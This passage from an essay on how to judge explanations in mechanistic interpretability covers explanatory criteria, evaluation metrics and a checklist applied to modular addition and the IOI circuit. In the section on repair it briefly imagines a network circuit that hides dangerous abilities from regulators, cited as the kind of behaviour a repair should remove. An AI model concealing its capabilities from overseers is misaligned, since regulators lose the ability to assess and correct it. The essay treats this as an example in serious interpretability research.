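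- **Computational:** what the machine computes and why. The modular addition network computes the remainder of a sum, because training rewarded it for that.
- **Algorithmic:** how the machine represents its input and output, and the steps from one to the other. Here the network represents numbers as angles and scores each possible answer with a cosine.
- **Implementation:** what physically carries out the steps. For a network, this is the multiplication of large tables of weights on computer chips.

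Researchers know nearly everything about a network's implementation and often know what it computes, so most of the dispute is about the algorithm. The clock and the pizza are different algorithms that produce the same answers. Calling a representation distributed describes how it encodes information, but not the steps in which the network uses it.

### A definition for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine several of these ideas in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

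A **model-level** explanation is about the neural network, not the larger system around it. A chatbot may also include a search tool, a method of choosing among likely words, or several models working together. When a model works out a sum in writing, an account of how it produces each token may not explain how the whole process reaches the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this as a limit of the field.

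An explanation is **ontic** if the things in it exist. The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. The story has causes in the right order, but there is no aether. The paper also counts the account in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* as non-ontic, because that account relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency.

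**Causal-mechanistic** means that the explanation follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but skips the steps. Some other explanations fall short in different ways:

- Ice cream sales are higher when there are more shark attacks, but only because hot weather raises both.
- "The heart exists to pump blood" gives the heart's purpose without the valves and muscles that do the pumping.
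- "Metal rods expand when heated" is a general law. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more and move further apart.

An explanation is **falsifiable** if some possible result would show it to be wrong. The claim that S-inhibition heads turn attention away from the repeated name is falsifiable, because patching those heads could have left the attention unchanged.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. A circuit is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's. Two programs that sort a list by different methods would be behaviourally faithful to each other, but neither would explain how the other works because their intermediate values would differ.

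They cite Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example of explanatory faithfulness and say that some other explanations are less faithful from layer to layer. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the clock algorithm, even the modular addition account is less faithful than it seemed.

The two authors argue that an explanation that correctly predicts the activity at every layer is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Philosophers have long used this argument to defend belief in electrons. The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker when researchers can adjust their description to fit. For example, Sutter and colleagues' false match for the carry also made correct predictions about new sums.

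### Behaviour, levels and the meaning of "feature"

Williams and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers have made some of these problems harder by treating internal mechanisms and outward behaviour as separate subjects. A mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, so researchers have to describe the behaviour before they can decide which parts matter. Unusual mistakes can also reveal which algorithm a model is using. For example, Wen and colleagues observed that addition errors were usually off by one, which is evidence about how the model handles carrying.

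Williams and colleagues also argue that there is more than one valid way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation, while another explains the firing in terms of ion channels. So when a larger autoencoder splits one feature into several, the result may be a finer division rather than an error. They recommend judging a set of parts by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

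This is sensible, but some divisions are still better than others. In the network that compares two pairs of symbols, for example, *p* and *q* together are a better part than either unit alone.

The word "feature" can refer either to something inside the network or to what it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The vehicle of a "Texas" feature might be a direction in activation space, and its content the state of Texas. Researchers can identify the vehicle correctly but misinterpret its content, for instance if the direction actually represents cowboys.

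Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria for deciding whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. Haiku's "Texas" activations met the last criterion, since Haiku answered as if Dallas were in California when they were replaced with "California" activations.

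### Explaining the whole system

Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that most research on explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, with a separate method for each situation. One method shows which parts of an input mattered most to a particular decision. Another identifies a change that would have led to a different decision, such as a higher income on a loan application. These methods are useful, but collecting their results doesn't show how the system works as a whole or what it will do with new inputs.

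One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. A method that highlighted the label would have shown that it mattered, but not why. Goh and colleagues found units inside the model that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

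The example is good evidence for looking inside a model, but weaker evidence that researchers need to explain the whole model, because a finding about a few units was enough. Kästner and Crook themselves accept that an explanation needn't cover every weight. The curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 has more than 50,000 weights, but its discoverers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

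Their charge also applies to some research on circuits. A circuit for a single task is an isolated result unless researchers describe its parts in terms that apply to other tasks. If we know only that a head matters for IOI, we can predict little about what it does in other sentences. If we also know that it copies the name it attends to, we can predict what it will do in any sentence where it attends to a name, though it may do something unrelated elsewhere.

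### Five ways to measure an explanation

Barez and colleagues are less concerned with what an explanation is than with how to compare one with another. They complain that researchers use incompatible measures, select favourable examples and reward explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful. They propose five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness.** A method that ranks parts by importance should agree with what happens when researchers change those parts.
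- **Completeness.** The parts should account for most of the behaviour. One measure is the share of prompts on which changing them has a meaningful effect.
- **Stability.** The findings should survive a different random start, slightly different settings or a rewording of the prompts.
- **Causal validity.** The parts should be necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. If ablating a circuit lowers the score by 3.0 on its own task and by 0.5 on each of two others, its specificity is 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.
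- **Human interpretability.** The explanation should help people. If they correctly predict 80% of a model's answers on new prompts with it and 65% without it, its utility is 0.15.

The paper recommends reporting all five, along with failures and comparisons with simpler methods. It acknowledges that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary, and that studies with people are slow and expensive, with results that depend on who takes part.

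A list of important heads could do well on the first four dimensions without anyone knowing what the heads compute. It could identify the right parts, cover most prompts, come out the same every time and pass the ablation tests. The fifth dimension might reveal this gap, if people given the list could predict the model's behavior no better than before. A standard for explanations should therefore explicitly require an account of what the parts do.

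### A checklist

The following list combines these requirements.

1. **The behaviour and the range of inputs.** Otherwise nobody can tell which parts are relevant or which failures count against the explanation.
2. **The contrast: why this and not that?** The parts that make GPT-2 small answer "Mary" rather than "John" may differ from those that make it answer with a name at all.
3. **The parts and what each computes.** Knowing only that a part matters is like knowing that a drug works.
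4. **How the parts combine.** The same two hidden numbers, *u* and *v*, can produce exclusive-or or "and", depending on the output weights.
5. **Why this yields the behaviour.** A set of true statements about the parts may still leave a gap before the answer.
6. **Correct predictions for new inputs and interventions.** With enough freedom, a researcher can make a description fit results that are already known.
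7. **What is left unexplained.** Someone who relies on the explanation needs to know where it might fail.
8. **A length that a person can use.** The full list of weights already predicts every output, but nobody can learn from it how the network works.

The table applies the list to three explanations: "it is distributed", the account of how a small network does modular addition with angles, and Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit.

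| Requirement | "It is distributed" | Angles for modular addition | IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour and range | **No.** It mentions neither a task nor any inputs. | **Yes.** It covers every pair of numbers in the addition table. | **Yes.** It covers sentences that introduce two names and repeat one. |
| 2. Contrast | **No.** It would be equally true if the answers were different. | **Yes.** It gives a score for each wrong answer as well as the right one. | **Yes.** It explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". |
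| 3. Parts and what they compute | **No.** It gives no part a job. | **Partly.** Units carry angles, but researchers dispute how the network combines two angles. | **Partly.** Seven classes of heads have jobs, but the MLP blocks have none. |
| 4. How they combine | **No.** "Many parts interact" doesn't say how. | **Yes.** The network adds up the scores from several frequencies. | **Yes.** Path patching traced the main signals from head to head. |
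| 5. Why this yields the behaviour | **No.** Nothing about the answer follows from it. | **Yes.** The cosine is highest at the right answer in both the clock and the pizza. | **Partly.** The steps favour "Mary", but only measurement shows that they outweigh the heads working against it. |
| 6. New predictions | **Partly.** It predicts mild, widespread damage when a unit is lost, but no particular answer. | **Partly.** It predicts which wrong answers come close, but the clock version missed a pattern in the activity. | **Partly.** It predicted more mistakes when both names repeat, but the circuit reproduces few of the model's ordinary mistakes. |
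| 7. What is left unexplained | **No.** It leaves out nearly everything without saying so. | **Yes.** The disputed step is easy to identify. | **Partly.** Wang and colleagues reported several gaps but missed the influence of the object. |
| 8. Usable length | **Yes.** It is one short sentence. | **Yes.** It has three steps. | **Yes.** Seven classes of heads fit in a small table. |

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because a short explanation is no use if it fails the other tests. The range of inputs matters too. The angle account does best, but it explains a tiny network that does one task, and it may not apply to how Llama 3 adds.

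Lillicrap and Kording set a more demanding test, which is whether someone could write the network by hand from the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations that someone could turn into working code, but the code doesn't have to match all of the network's abilities. The angle account passes for modular addition, since a programmer can calculate the cosines and pick the highest score. The account of curve detectors also passes. A programmer could turn the IOI account into a few lines of code that find the names and output the one that occurs once, but the account wouldn't help anyone write the rest of GPT-2 small.

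The test can also be passed without understanding the network. A programmer who has never looked inside Llama 3 can write a program that adds better than it does, but this shows only that the programmer understands addition. To be evidence about the network, a handwritten version should go through similar intermediate steps and make similar mistakes. The handmade curve detectors are good evidence because researchers built them within the same architecture and compared their responses with those of the original detectors on the same images.

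### Does anyone have to understand it?

The first seven requirements are about whether an explanation is correct and informative, and the eighth is about whether people can use it. Philosophers disagree over whether the eighth belongs on the list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts Carl Hempel's account, which is about the logical form of an explanation, with Salmon's view that an explanation has to involve real processes. For those who follow Salmon and treat explanations as structures in the world, a mechanism can explain a behaviour even if nobody understands it.

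Some philosophers say that an explanation has to give someone understanding. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues, points out that some of them would accept an inaccurate toy model if it showed how a system is organised, while other philosophers would accept an accurate model that people barely understand. The paper doesn't settle the dispute, but it advises researchers to say how much of an explanation has to be intelligible, and to whom. An idea that baffles one generation of scientists may be routine for the next, and a specialist can follow an account of attention heads that would mean nothing to a doctor using the model.

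Even if an explanation only has to be true, the full list of weights isn't a good one, because it includes many details that make no difference to the behaviour and leaves out what each part computes. The dispute over whether an explanation must also be understandable matters most if researchers remove everything irrelevant and still have a million necessary steps. Yarkoni would call that a correct explanation that no single person can hold in mind. Someone who requires understanding would say that researchers had only the material for an explanation.

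It seems better to judge whether an explanation is accurate separately from whether people find it satisfying. Researchers could use a million-step account to predict what the model will do, and a computer could check each step, even if no one could read it all. A short account can feel satisfying and still be false.

### What the explanation is for

The standard also depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. Dmitry Vaintrob, whom Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote, says that people can interpret a neural network only at a given level of precision. At the highest precision, an explanation would include a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the choice of how to measure precision also depends on people's goals.

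To predict what a system will do, a person may not need to know its parts. Weather forecasters used barometers successfully, and a table of a model's past mistakes might predict its next ones. But such patterns may stop holding when the inputs change. Knowing the mechanism can then help, as it did when Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict that long lists would cause a model to make errors.

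For **repair**, the parts matter more, as do alternative routes to the same answer and other behaviours that use the same parts. Someone making the repair also needs to know whether the behaviour is unwanted. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits for concealing information: one for hiding dangerous abilities from regulators, one for withholding people's home addresses, and one for declining to diagnose chest pain and telling the user to get emergency help. All three might look like "deception" to someone studying the network, but a repair should remove only the first.

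Assurance is the most demanding purpose for an explanation, because the part left unexplained may contain the danger. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. That may be enough to learn how a model usually picks a name, but it is little help in understanding rare failures. Under the European Commission's proposed AI Act, which Kästner and Crook quote, people overseeing high-risk systems were to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of those systems. No circuit for a single task could provide that understanding, and even a complete account of the model would leave out the tools and other software around it.

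An explanation can be simpler when its purpose is to satisfy curiosity. A scientist who wants to know how a network could do modular addition may be content with the idea of adding angles and not mind which version of the middle step a particular network uses.

A person's purpose determines which question an explanation must answer and how precise the answer has to be. Whether the answer is right still depends on the network, so the quality of an explanation is not a matter of taste.
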